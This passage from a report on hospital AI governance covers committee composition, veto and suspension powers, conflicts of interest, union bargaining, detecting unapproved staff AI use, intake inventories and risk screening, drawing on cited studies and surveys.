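The security officer checks where the data goes and who could break in. For an AI agent, the officer also checks what it can do in other systems and whether a malicious message from outside could redirect it. The privacy officer checks whether the tool reads more of the record than it needs and how long the vendor keeps that data. Lawyers negotiate the liability cap and the terms for notice of model changes. Compliance staff identify which rules apply to the tool and later check that clinics keep to the committee's conditions. A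 committee made up only of these four groups could easily approve a secure, lawful tool that doesn't help staff or patients.

Finance staff can work out what a tool costs beyond its licence. If clinicians spend thirty seconds checking each of 3,000 drafts a week, Larkmere pays for 25 hours of checking a week, which it has to weigh against the typing time saved.

An ethicist looks at who a tool could harm, both when it errs and when it works. An interviewee in *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) described a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. The patients it flagged included people who needed a wheelchair or had no transport, who would suffer most from a double-booked slot if they did come. Reviewing the model's variables would not have revealed this, because the harm came from how the clinic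 planned to use the prediction.

Patient members are the hardest to recruit. Parker and colleagues heard that hospitals face legal and practical obstacles to showing outsiders the full review, and struggle to find or train patients who can follow it. Some hospitals consult an existing patient committee, and others rely on ethics staff who know the research on patients' opinions. *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025) quotes a radiation oncologist in the United Kingdom who said that patients sat on the hospital's governance panel and on a parallel panel of their own. Hospitals can avoid much of the difficulty by giving patients less to review, such as twenty sample drafts and the notice that AI helped write them, which patients can read without seeing a contract.

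A committee with all these seats may be too large to decide anything, a concern raised by a medical physicist in the same study. One solution is a core of six or seven voting members who call in the others when a request involves their field.

### From one person's judgement to a standing committee

Many hospitals began with no committee. Nong, Hamasha and colleagues interviewed 17 people at 13 US academic medical centres between October 2022 and January 2023 for *How Academic Medical Centers Govern AI Prediction Tools* (2024), and found three forms of governance. Centres with "well-defined" governance had explicit and thorough procedures for reviewing models. Those with "emerging" governance were adapting the procedures they already used for decision support or electronic health records. Under "interpersonal" governance, one person decided which models to use, with no consistent requirement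 to evaluate them. Becker's Hospital Review summarises the findings in *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*.

One well-informed person can decide faster than any committee and may decide well, but nobody checks that person's judgement, and the hospital loses its whole process when they change jobs. Nong told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs in 2025 that researchers would want to see a standing committee review every tool. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* links each of the three forms to the resources an institution has, so a hospital may rely on interpersonal governance because it has nobody else to ask.

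The interviews also show that a formal process does not guarantee attention to a given problem. The interviewers left inequity until last to learn whether anyone would raise it unprompted. Only 4 of the 13 centres counted bias or equity among their priorities. According to *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers*, which draws on the same interviews, attention to these issues generally depended on one person's interest in them.

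These findings are partly out of date, because the participants were talking about predictive AI and ChatGPT came out halfway through the interviews. Most participants were informatics or data leaders, who may see their own procedures more favourably than a ward nurse would.

Practice was still uneven when Ganesh and colleagues interviewed 22 people from 15 institutions, most of them radiology staff in the US and UK, between March 2024 and March 2025. Committees tended to start because a few motivated clinicians pushed for them, often unpaid and sometimes with medical students or residents doing part of the work. One radiologist said AI arrived so gradually that a department could end up with five tools and no quality tracking for any of them. The researchers sought people with governance experience through professional contacts, conferences and referrals, so hospitals with no governance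 are probably more common than the sample suggests.

Interview research in China has concentrated on attitudes and skills. Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Perceptions and Attitudes to Adopting Generative AI in Professional Settings*, followed senior hospital leaders over time. *Hospital Human Resource Managers' Perspectives on Organizational Readiness for Generative AI Skills* covered managers at two large hospitals, whose answers sometimes shifted between generative AI and other AI. There is more about authority in a case study by Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, which used 17 internal documents to reconstruct 18 months of AI deployment at the First Hospital of Hebei Medical University. The hospital set up a medical AI laboratory by formal administrative order and recorded which clinical and technical teams held which decision rights.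 Most of the authors work at the hospital, so this is an insider's account. Unlike the volunteers in Ganesh's study, the laboratory had a mandate from the start, and its existence did not depend on anyone's enthusiasm.

### A new committee or an existing one

Yale New Haven Health added an AI implementation advisory committee to its existing digital governance rather than create a separate structure for AI. Lee Schwamm, its chief digital health officer, said in *Making AI Guidance a Part of Digital Health Governance* (Cheney, 2025) that about 15 percent of the health system's digital applications openly used AI, and that the share could reach 60 percent within a year. Two parallel systems would then be reviewing largely the same software. Schwamm chairs the committee, and the members he names are mostly senior officers for information, data and quality, along with specialists who develop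 and implement AI tools. They come from both the hospitals and the medical school.

Liao and colleagues report that UW Health first formed a separate workgroup for each predictive model, with doctors, nurses, data scientists and IT staff as the project required. The workgroups adapted quickly and knew their subject, but nobody could see all the models at once, and standards could differ between groups. UW Health therefore created a Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee as the single entry point for clinical models.

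An existing committee already has a budget, a meeting slot and a place in the purchasing process. But reviewers used to checking whether software connects safely to the network may never ask whether its drafts leave out a stopped drug. A new committee can ask the right questions from the start, though it has to establish itself in the organisation, and staff may see it as one more form to fill in. The Yale arrangement seems the better fit for Larkmere, which gets much of its AI through the EHR, provided that someone who can judge text joins the reviewers.

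### One body or several

UW Health kept its workgroups after creating its central committee, and now calls them algorithm subcommittees. The person who wants a model fills in the first part of an intake form. If the central committee accepts the case for the model, it appoints a subcommittee with the right expertise. The subcommittee completes the form, tests the model and keeps meeting after deployment to monitor its performance. The central committee, which includes a law professor and staff from the diversity office, sets common principles and reports to existing clinical and informatics leaders in the university and the health system.

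The structure excludes financial models with no clear link to care, and may also exclude AI inside an FDA-approved device that the hospital cannot modify and whose performance is well established. By 2022, across nine applications, it had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one model that the reviewers judged too weak to deploy. These cases are few and all involve predictive models, so they can't show how the structure would handle dozens of language-model features a year.

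Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, has three standing bodies: an AI Governance Steering Committee, a Clinical AI Advisory Group, and an AI and Automation Working Group. Together they review every AI use, whether the network built it or bought it, along with software that automates routine processes. The programme's leadership comes from ten functions:

- data science, digital technology, and clinical documentation and decision support;
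- legal, enterprise risk, finance and human resources;
- external affairs, network growth and network strategy.

The list has no separate entry for nursing, ethics or patients, although clinicians have a channel through the advisory group. It does include strategy and growth, so the people who choose the network's direction belong to the programme that reviews its tools. Parker and colleagues advise keeping strategy out of governance. Including strategy staff may spare reviewers from spending weeks on products nobody intends to buy, but a reviewer might find it awkward to oppose a tool in front of the colleague whose growth plan depends on it.

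Large systems also have to decide how much to leave to each site. Parker and colleagues found that some handled legal and privacy review centrally while individual sites judged performance and clinical fit. Others centralised the review and left the final decision to the sites. For Larkmere, one privacy review of the drafting tool would serve all forty clinics, but clinicians at some clinics might have less time to check the drafts than those at others.

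### Advice, veto and the power to overrule

Parker and colleagues describe three ways to assign the final decision. In some systems, whoever controls the budget for the tool decides, with the review as guidance. In others, the review team or a larger governance group either makes the decision or gives a recommendation to executives, who then decide.

The budget holder has a fair claim to make the decision, because they answer for the results and know what else the money could buy. At Larkmere, however, the budget holder is the director of primary care, who asked for the tool. Executives can weigh a tool against the needs of the whole organisation, but they may already have announced the partnership with the vendor. A committee with binding power is somewhat independent of both, but if it is too cautious and rejects a useful tool, the doctors, not the committee's members, bear the consequences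 and keep typing until ten at night.

A committee may also not use all of its formal power. A US radiation oncologist told Ganesh and colleagues that the hospital's committee mostly sent requests back for better documentation, partly because it feared that people would bypass it if it refused too forcefully. The oncologist also said that committees elsewhere saw themselves as a "toll booth". A refusal holds only if the committee controls something the requester needs, such as a signature on the contract or the ability to turn the tool on in the EHR.

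UCI Health ties review to purchasing. Vendors complete a long questionnaire on data privacy, algorithm transparency and possible bias, and IT staff, data scientists and AI researchers assess the answers before a proposal reaches the AI Governance Committee. The chief medical information officer, Deepti Pandita, leads the committee, which includes the chief medical officer, the nursing executive, compliance officers, lawyers and operational leaders. Pandita's rule is that everyone who will use, implement, maintain or govern a tool gets a seat. This process catches purchases well, but features that the EHR vendor adds at no charge don't go through procurement. UCI's second review of built-in algorithms helps catch those.

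Hospital officials cannot overturn a research ethics board's refusal. Larkmere could give its committee the same authority over high-risk tools and let it only advise on the rest. If executives insist on being able to overrule the committee, the charter can at least require a named executive to sign the override and give reasons. Few people will sign such a document lightly, and it establishes in advance who is responsible for the decision.

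The committee's authority depends partly on whom it reports to. A chief information officer whose bonus is tied to launching tools on time is a poor final judge of whether to delay one. A committee that reports to the chief medical officer or the board's quality committee can take a disagreement to someone with less at stake in the launch.

### Stopping a tool already in use

Approvals can wait for the next monthly meeting, but faults often need action sooner. Suppose a Larkmere nurse notices on a Friday evening that the tool's drafts have begun to list adult doses for children. If only the full committee can suspend the tool, it will stay in use for another three weeks, until the next meeting.

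Joyce and colleagues recommend that governance bodies decide beforehand who is accountable for final safety decisions, how a serious event is reported to senior leaders, and how to pause or remove a tool in an emergency. They also recommend that every tool have an internal technology owner, even when a vendor supplies it. Some health systems give this job to someone in IT. The hospital would need the owner on Friday evening, because a doctor with the authority to stop the drafts may not know how to switch them off.

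The Hebei hospital was running three AI pathways, for triage before consultations, cancer case discussions and drug monitoring. According to Tian and colleagues, it temporarily suspended one of them because staff had not settled who had the authority to update it. Tian and colleagues argue that hospitals work out such arrangements largely by running into problems during deployment. That is probably true of the finer details, but before deployment a hospital can name the person who may shut a system down.

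It makes sense to give more people the authority to stop a tool than to approve one. For Larkmere's drafts, a needless pause would only mean some extra typing for doctors, so an on-call medical leader could suspend them on their own authority and the committee could review the decision within days. Stopping a tool can itself be dangerous once a hospital has given up the old way of working. If nobody sorts messages by hand any more, for example, the hospital needs a staffed fallback before anyone switches off an AI triage tool.

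### Members with a stake in the tool

An AI committee can copy the pharmacy committee's declaration of interests with few changes. The declaration should cover shares, consulting fees, paid talks and seats on a vendor's advisory board. It should also cover the hospital's own vendor discounts and development partnerships, since members with no personal interest may still feel pressure to protect a valuable relationship.

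In-house projects are harder to handle because the builders are colleagues and often the best experts available. Involving them in the review adds expertise, but it can also leave them judging their own work. Yale New Haven's committee includes people who develop AI tools, and the health system has several applications built in-house. At UCI Health, Pandita leads the committee while her team builds a language model on the hospital's own servers. In Hebei, one laboratory covers algorithm development, clinical research and the move into practice.

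The usual remedy is for the builders to present the tool, answer questions and leave before the vote, and for someone else to chair that item. Joyce and colleagues advise keeping the deployment and governance teams separate for the same reason. If a hospital has only four data scientists and all of them have worked on the project, recusal would leave nobody able to interpret the test results, so it is worth paying an outside reviewer from a university or another hospital.

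### Approval through other bodies

Some hospitals have released a language model without putting it through an AI committee. The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels built an assistant into its EHR that answers doctors' questions from the patient's record and the medical literature. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel) reports that the hospital's medical direction collectively authorised live use after the ethics committee had classed the project as a practice study. The team completed a formal privacy risk assessment before launch, with advice from the data protection officer. A network of doctors from several specialties, the "EHR champions", helped define the uses and tried the assistant in a one-hour session before it went live. They still test new models before everyone else gets them, and the hospital can reject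 a model based on their feedback.

The route was quick and gave practising doctors influence, but its weakness was that the description of the tool didn't match how doctors used it. The hospital had designed the assistant to leave clinical decision-making unchanged, yet in about a quarter of the 482 pilot conversations doctors asked for help with a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. After the pilot with 28 doctors, the hospital extended the assistant to nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months. The champions were all physicians. A standing committee that included a nurse might have asked what nurses would use the assistant for, and a new review after the pilot could have examined the diagnostic questions.

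University Hospital Bonn needed agreement from five bodies for the model it runs on its own computers. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, Nowak, Laß and colleagues list what each one contributed:

| Body | What it provided or required |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Funding and the formal basis for running the system |
| Data protection officer | An assessment of data flows and safeguards, and deletion of chats within 30 days |
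| Information security officer | A live audit and a separate document on architecture and access |
| Works council | Voluntary use, and no usage statistics for monitoring employees |
| Compliance department | A finding that the hospital was a deployer under the EU AI Act, and a course before access |

Each body knew its own field, and the conditions were specific enough to check. Staff can't log in, for example, until they have passed the course. But none of the listed conditions concerned how often the model's answers were right. The evidence on accuracy came from a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists. Of the 16 who used the model to draft conclusions from imaging findings, three reported at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm a patient if left uncorrected. The radiologists reported no critical errors when they used it to correct grammar or translate reports. The model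 now serves a hospital with more than 10,000 employees, most of whom do work that the pilot never covered. Someone has to decide which of the pilot's lessons apply to a surgeon or a ward pharmacist, but none of the five bodies is responsible for doing so.

### Staff and unions

Bonn's works council could set conditions because German law gives such councils a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. In the United States, that kind of power comes mainly from union contracts and labour law. UC Davis Health in California, for example, first gave an ambient scribe to its doctors, who have no union there. To extend the scribe to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, it had to give their unions 30 days' notice, and state law required it to negotiate in good faith over the change in working conditions.

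Wright, Seaters and DeLemos (2026) report in *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* that the unions feared managers would use the recordings to watch and discipline staff, and that the AI scribe would begin to make diagnoses. The unions also asked about patient privacy, training and the supply of devices. The health system made use optional, provided tablets, required training and set the recordings to delete after 30 days. It promised not to use the recordings for monitoring, but kept a fairly wide right to act on policy violations and misuse that came to its attention.

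The two sides then agreed on an 11-week pilot with 15 primary care clinicians, whom they chose together. The health system's analytics oversight committee, made up of physician leaders, lawyers and other managers, approved and monitored the expansion. The clinicians used the scribe in 5,403 of 8,100 visits and spent an average of 6 minutes on each note, compared with 14 minutes for colleagues outside the pilot. Those colleagues worked in other specialties, so the gap is a poor measure of the scribe's effect. The vendor ran the satisfaction survey and did not show the health system the questions. The unions still accepted a wider launch. The pilot is weak evidence about the scribe, but it gave staff a chance to find problems before the tool reached everyone.

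Bargaining gave these clinicians more power than a committee seat would have, because a duty to negotiate can delay a launch and one vote in twelve can't. But bargaining covers working conditions, and a tool may be pleasant to work with and still bad for patients. The Bonn condition shows how protecting staff can conflict with protecting patients. To find out whether some doctors send every draft unread, a committee needs figures on individual use, which a works council will want to forbid. Figures for whole clinics may satisfy both sides.

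Staff influence is also growing without unions, though from a low level. Diaz (2026) reports in *The new voice in health system AI decisions* that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic help shape AI investments and the design of tools. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, a survey of 36 US research institutions, found that 22 made decisions about generative AI from the top down. Senior leaders took part in nearly all of them, but nurses and patients took part far less often.

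### Small hospitals without data scientists

The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, recommend a multidisciplinary committee, validation on local data and continuous monitoring. According to OR Manager (2025), legal scholars replied in JAMA that this may be "aspirational" for many hospitals. Even an academic centre in Nong's study had only half of a statistician's time and whatever time two colleagues could spare. Another participant said that small hospitals typically just take the vendor's package. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review of 19 published frameworks, found that they largely lacked quality and were hard to put into practice.

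Nong told Tradeoffs that such hospitals face two bad choices: use tools they cannot validate, or avoid AI and lose any benefit it might bring. But a hospital can also check a tool partially. Parker and colleagues found governance teams of one to three people who sometimes relied on the developer's performance figures, checked privacy, law and IT themselves, and used a small pilot to learn how the tool performed locally.

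A 25-bed hospital could put AI on the agenda of its existing quality committee, with the head of nursing, a doctor, the pharmacist and whoever handles privacy. Its reviewers could check 100 drafted replies against the records without knowing statistics, which would take five hours at three minutes each. This check would catch a fault that appears in one draft in ten but could easily miss a fault that appears in one in 200, so the hospital should begin with messages where a rare mistake does little harm, such as questions about parking or appointment times. It could also wait a year and ask two similar hospitals what went wrong.

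Hospitals can share other work. Parker and colleagues describe a network in which experienced health systems advise others one to one, and a company that used a grant to validate certain kinds of tool free of charge. They urge large systems to publish their intake forms and monitoring procedures. Nong would go further and revive the model of the regional extension centres, which helped under-resourced practices and hospitals adopt electronic records. A shared centre could test an EHR feature once for fifty hospitals, though each hospital would still have to find out how quickly its own staff record that a drug has been stopped.

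## Finding the tools that need review

Before a committee can review a tool, it has to be told that the tool exists and agree that the tool falls within its remit. People noticed risk scores because connecting one to the record system usually required a project. A language model can arrive without such a project, as a new button in software the hospital already owns or on a nurse's phone.

### What counts as AI

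Advocate Health, a large health system in the US Southeast and Midwest, starts from a very wide definition. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, describe the rules its staff drew up after a literature review, interviews and a design workshop. They count as AI any "computer system(s) capable of activities normally associated with human cognitive effort", and deliberately include tools with no direct link to care. Taken literally, that covers a pocket calculator, so the framework makes three exclusions:

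- simple scoring systems and rule-based tools, if users can reasonably judge how well they perform and take responsibility for it;
- physical medical devices that contain AI, because the FDA already has rules for evaluating and monitoring them;
- AI in research that an IRB has approved, if any human subjects give informed consent to its use.

A pneumonia score that gives one point for each of five warning signs would meet the first exclusion, since a doctor can add it up by hand. A language model would not, because nobody can retrace how it reached an answer. The device exclusion covers only hardware, so Advocate still reviews stand-alone programs that the FDA has cleared. The research exclusion needs watching when a study ends, because a clinic that used a tool in the trial may keep using it without review. Wells and colleagues expect other health systems to adapt these rules to local conditions.

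A wide definition can give a committee more tools than it can review. Most health systems in *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand*, a press release from the health technology company Elion, received four to six new AI requests a month, while half completed fewer than three decisions. Suppose Larkmere runs 400 applications and 60 percent of them use AI, the share that Yale New Haven's digital chief thought possible at Yale New Haven. At three decisions a month, Larkmere's committee would need more than six years to review them all. Advocate's definition is workable because a short screen clears about half of the tools it reviews as low-risk. Even so, staff may stop submitting forms if they need one for a tool as simple as a spelling checker.

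Narrow definitions save that work but miss some tools. A committee that covers only clinical tools won't see the program that ranks job applicants, and one that works from purchase orders won't see free tools. A narrow definition also makes it easier to avoid review by describing a tool differently. Larkmere's director of primary care could call the reply-drafting tool a typing aid and, under some definitions, skip the review.

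A hospital can avoid much of this by using two definitions, a wide one for tools that go on the inventory and a narrower one for tools that get a full review. Listing a tool takes a few minutes, and the list is useful even for tools that nobody examines closely. When a vendor announces a fault, for example, the hospital can check the list to see whether it has the product.

### The intake form and the inventory

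At Advocate, the business owner of a clinical tool must be a clinical leader. The form asks for six things, which Larkmere's director might answer like this:

| Item on the form | Entry for the reply-drafting tool |
|---|---|
| Existing problem | Patients send several thousand portal messages a week, and doctors answer many of them in the evening |
| Intended use | Drafts replies to non-urgent messages; a clinician checks and sends each one |
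| Expected benefits | Less typing per message and faster answers |
| Risks, including the worst case | A draft tells a patient to keep taking a drug that a cardiologist stopped; the doctor sends it unread and the patient has a serious bleed |
| Published and unpublished information on development, validation and performance | The vendor's test report, two published studies, and error figures from a hospital that already uses the tool |
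| FDA approvals, if applicable | None; the vendor's written reasons for treating the tool as outside device regulation |

The worst-case entry is probably the most useful, because the person requesting the tool has to describe how it could hurt someone. For a language model, a committee should also ask for the underlying model's name and version, what data the vendor sends to it, and whether the tool can change anything in another system.

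Wells and colleagues say that the staff who screen requests must be able to reject any that lack adequate documentation. Otherwise reviewers have to search for the missing evidence themselves, which slows down the queue. In Advocate's early experience, many tools lacked the evidence to support their use and needed a pilot or further research first.

The completed form becomes the tool's first entry in the inventory, which Wells and colleagues want to be a "single source of truth" for who is responsible for each tool and what monitoring it needs. Few hospitals seem to have such an inventory yet. In a survey by the market research firm Black Book Research, 29 percent of respondents had policies in force on model inventories, sign-offs and lineage (the record of where a model and its data came from), and 48 percent were still drafting them, according to Advisory Board (2025). The firm's *U.S.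 Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* reports that 37 percent tracked data inputs and model versions incompletely. A third blamed slow progress on unclear ownership between IT, quality and compliance.

An intake form works only when somebody makes a request. Language models also enter hospitals in four ways that involve no request at all.

### Features that arrive inside existing software

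A vendor can add an AI summary button to a product the hospital bought years ago. At a July 2026 meeting of about 50 health system executives, academics and sponsors, speakers described AI features that switched on inside HR systems and finance and supply software without intake committees ever seeing them. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) gives no count of such features. In the article, Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, expects nearly every product a health system buys to contain a component that is built on an AI model and updated on the vendor's schedule. No hospital could monitor all of these components, so she thinks hospitals will choose vendors partly by how well the vendors monitor their own products.

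Purchase records show a new AI feature only if it comes with a new contract or a renewal. Release notes, in which a vendor lists the changes in each version, are more timely, but someone has to read them for every product. The vendor may also describe the feature as "smart search" without mentioning a model. A hospital can improve both methods by requiring vendors to announce AI features separately and deliver them switched off.

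The best-known figures on detection come from a survey of 51 health care organisations by the foundation of CHIME, a professional body for health care IT executives. The software company Censinet published the results in Censinet's *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025):

| Finding | Share of the 51 organisations |
|---|---|
| Has an AI governance committee | 84% |
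| Has a formal, documented process that requires approval before AI goes into use | 59% |
| Finds AI features through informal, ad hoc discovery | 51% |
| Finds AI features through vendors' release notes | 51% |
| Uses automated monitoring of products to detect AI features | about 10% (five organisations) |
| Feels "very confident" of identifying emerging AI risks | 8% |

From these percentages, at least 13 of the organisations had a committee but no formal requirement to get its approval. The gap between the share with committees and the share with automated monitoring is larger, but the survey did not cover inventories, so a hospital that kept a good one by hand could be among the 90 percent without automated monitoring. With only 51 organisations in the sample, the true share with automated monitoring could be anywhere from about 4 to 21 percent, even if they were selected at random. Censinet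 sells risk management software and presents the result as a warning against manual spreadsheets. Still, the reliance on chance discovery fits what the executives described seven months later.

### Chat assistants with no fixed use

A general assistant often comes with an office software licence, so the hospital knows it has the tool but not what staff use it for. On an intake form, the accurate "intended use" would be any task staff choose to give it. One children's hospital launched its own assistant in November 2023 so employees could explore how a language model might help their work, according to *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*.

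Licence records show only who has access. To learn what staff use the tools for, someone has to read a sample of the conversations, with names removed, or ask the staff. The diagnostic questions at Saint-Luc in Brussels were found by reading conversations. But a sample of a few hundred will miss rare uses, and logs don't record what a doctor did with an answer after copying it into a note. Staff agreements like the one in Bonn may also limit how closely a hospital can examine staff use.

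It helps to treat a repeated use of an assistant as a separate tool. If Larkmere's discharge nurses paste every patient's notes into the assistant each afternoon with the same saved instructions, they have made a discharge-summary tool. That tool needs an owner and an entry in the inventory, even though the hospital has already approved the assistant.

### Tools that staff use on their own

Several surveys show that clinicians use language models widely, but few separate approved tools from unapproved ones.

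Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, surveyed all 70 hospitalists, clinicians who care for inpatients, at a large urban academic hospital in August and September 2025. The hospital had neither endorsed nor blocked any AI tool. Of the 54 who replied, 36 (67 percent) used AI in clinical work. Twenty-eight of them mainly used OpenEvidence, a service that draws on journals and guidelines to answer medical questions and is free to verified US clinicians. Only four mainly used ChatGPT. Thirty-one users had asked AI for a list of possible diagnoses, and the same number had asked for testing or treatment options, though most said they did each rarely.

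The survey covered one department at one hospital, and the researchers think 67 percent is probably too high because people who don't use AI had less reason to answer. The frequencies are also uncertain because the survey defined "rarely" as up to a quarter of the time without specifying whether that meant a quarter of all patients or only of those with an unclear diagnosis.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about use, 72 percent used AI for at least one of 17 listed purposes, and another 9 percent were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The survey's headline figure of 81 percent combines these two groups. The most common purpose was summarising research and standards of care, at 39 percent, and 19 percent had AI draft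 replies to portal messages, as Larkmere plans to. The association didn't check whether the physicians' institutions had deployed the tools, so the survey doesn't measure unsanctioned use. The 9 percent who were unsure what their practice offered are also unlikely to know whether a tool has approval.

Nurses report similar levels of use. Carter (2026), in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, found that 65 percent of 1,136 US nurses had used generative AI for a work task in the past year. One in five didn't know whether their workplace had a policy on AI in patient care. The respondents came from a commercial online panel, whose members may be keener on technology than most nurses.

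Direct questions about unauthorised tools produce much lower figures. Wolters Kluwer (2026) commissioned a survey of health care workers in December 2025, half of them administrators and half care providers. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 40 percent of the 518 respondents had come across an unauthorised tool at work. Seventeen percent had used one, and one in ten had done so for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer sells AI tools to hospitals, so it benefits from concern about the free ones. The 17 percent may also be too low, since respondents had to admit to breaking a rule. Some also won't know they have broken one, because a doctor may not think of OpenEvidence as unauthorised if the hospital has said nothing about it.

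In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026), doctors mostly used ChatGPT through personal accounts on private devices. They used it for second opinions, rare conditions and explanations for patients. One had it turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. The survey excluded anyone who didn't already use some form of AI at work, so its 357 responses can show why doctors use ChatGPT this way but not how many do.

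Each way of finding such use can miss much of it. Network logs record visits to public chat services from the hospital's computers and wireless network, but not from a phone on a mobile connection. They usually show that someone opened the site, but not whether that person typed in a patient's history. Purchase and expense records show paid subscriptions but not free services, including the one Bagla's hospitalists liked best. Anonymous staff surveys can cover use on private phones, but they rely on people's memory and honesty.

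An amnesty lets staff report the tools they use without being punished. Digital Health Insights' *Shadow AI* (2026) suggests one in which the committee offers approved alternatives in return, but gives no example of a hospital that has tried this. Staff who have put identifiable records into a personal account are the least likely to come forward. A US hospital can promise not to discipline them, but privacy law still requires it to assess whether disclosing the records was a breach. The hospital should explain this before the amnesty opens.

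### Applications and agents that employees build

Employees can now make their own tools. In *AI governance has to follow the work*, Josephson (2026) reports that a product manager at Oracle described how AI could help someone build an application in a day. By January 2024, some of the Swedish doctors had programmed tools through ChatGPT, including one who used them to get information quickly before making decisions.

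A tool that staff build themselves has no contract, vendor or release notes, but it needs a model and some data, and a hospital can look for both. Administrators of an approved AI platform can list the agents that staff have built on it. The hospital can find other projects through bills for access to a developer's models and through requests to connect to the EHR or export records in bulk. These checks won't find a spreadsheet on a laptop into which a nurse pastes text from a chatbot.

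A definition of AI can miss some of these tools. Suppose a Larkmere pharmacist asks a language model to write a dose calculator. The finished program contains only rules and no model, so it might count as a rule-based tool and go unreviewed. But if none of its users can read the code, they can't judge its performance, and it shouldn't qualify for an exclusion like Advocate's.

Larkmere could require registration only once a tool reads patient data, has a second user, or can change something in another system, because registering every experiment would discourage people from trying things. For agents, the inventory should list each permission separately. Josephson gives the example of an agent that handles referrals. Reading a letter, suggesting a destination, placing the referral in a queue and updating the record are different roles, and the description "automates referrals" doesn't show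 which of them the agent has.

Staff also need to know the rules before they start building. Judy Molenaar, chief information security officer at the health network company Surescripts, described telling employees which models they may use, for which purposes and in which environments. Employees who are told only to use AI responsibly have to decide these things themselves.

### Whether strict gatekeeping drives staff to unapproved tools

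Many people in the field think that strict or slow governance pushes staff towards unapproved tools. Petersson and colleagues argue that restrictive rules may intensify unapproved use when staff find the official systems unresponsive. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, argue that staff keep working around slow institutions, and that approved tools make this less tempting if they arrive quickly and people trust them. The argument is plausible, since a doctor with a patient waiting won't postpone a question until the committee's next meeting. But neither team measured what happened to unapproved use after a hospital tightened or loosened its rules.

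The surveys give only indirect and mixed evidence. Two-thirds of the hospitalists surveyed by Bagla and colleagues used AI at a hospital that blocked nothing, so unapproved use can spread without strict rules. But 7 of the 18 who didn't use AI said one reason was that no tool was endorsed by the hospital or available in its systems, so the lack of approval may have deterred them.

Among the nurses, Carter found no clear link between having a policy and using AI. After adjustment for role, training, support and other factors, the odds of use with a policy were 0.72 times the odds without one (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 1.07). This result is compatible with half the odds or with no difference. The survey counted approved and unapproved tools together and did not record how strict each policy was.

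The usual remedy is to offer staff an approved assistant. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* describes a medical centre that bars staff from putting proprietary data into public AI tools and gives them an in-house version of GPT-4. City of Hope, a US cancer centre, wants 80 to 90 percent of one-off AI use to move to its own platform, but has not reported a result. Its chief AI and analytics officer, Nasim Eftekhari, said that telling doctors to stop using OpenEvidence works only if the approved alternative is "as good or better".

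Privacy concerns may lead staff to prefer an approved tool. In the American Medical Association survey, 71 percent of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using tools from outside their institution, compared with 42 percent for the institution's own. Preferences about quality may have the opposite effect. In a show of hands at the July 2026 meeting, most people indicated that they had an approved AI at work, almost everybody preferred a different one in private life, and almost everybody would be tempted to use it at work if they could get away with it. This is weak evidence, but those present were largely the people who run such programmes.

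A proper test would compare hospitals that introduce an assistant at different times and track traffic to public chat services before and after each launch. It would also need an anonymous survey, because traffic on the hospital's network falls when people switch to their phones.

Rader and Brownstein add that speed without public trust can backfire. The NHS in England reports large operational gains from a data platform run by Palantir, yet about 60,000 patients withdrew their records over roughly four months in 2026. This case involved patients and a data contract rather than staff and an AI tool, but patients may also object if a hospital rushes out an assistant that reads their records.

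An approved assistant is worth having even if it doesn't reduce unapproved use much, because the hospital can control by contract what happens to the data and has records to examine when something goes wrong. Larkmere would do better to launch its own assistant before it blocks the public ones, because a few months without either would give staff time to get used to working on their phones.

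## Sorting requests by risk

After a completed intake form puts a tool on the inventory, someone still has to decide how closely to examine it. A spelling checker should not go through the same review as a tool that writes to patients about their medicines. Advocate Health has published the questions it uses to sort tools by risk, so Larkmere's request can serve as a test of its FAIR-AI framework.

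### Ten screening questions and an in-depth review

A member of the data science team starts with ten yes-or-no questions. A tool gets a low risk rating only if every answer is "no" or "not applicable", and any "yes" sends it to an in-depth review. The table paraphrases the questions from Wells and colleagues and adds plausible answers for Larkmere's reply-drafting tool, where a clinician checks each draft.

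| Screening question | Larkmere's answer |
|---|---|
| Could the tool cause more than minor harm to patients, employees or others? | Yes: a draft could tell a patient to keep taking a drug that a cardiologist stopped |
| Could it damage patients' trust in their clinicians or the health system? | No: a clinician answers for every message |
| Does it use, or wrongly leave out, traits with a history of discrimination, such as race, sex or income, without good evidence and reasons? | No: the vendor has tested how drafts change when these details change |
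| Could it lead to decisions that differ between such groups? | Yes: access to care already differs between them |
| Does it touch the beginning or end of life, consent, or patients' capacity to decide? | No: the director has excluded such messages, including all those from pregnant and hospice patients |
| Does it support decisions on coding, billing, employment, or the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease? | Yes: some drafts discuss treatment |
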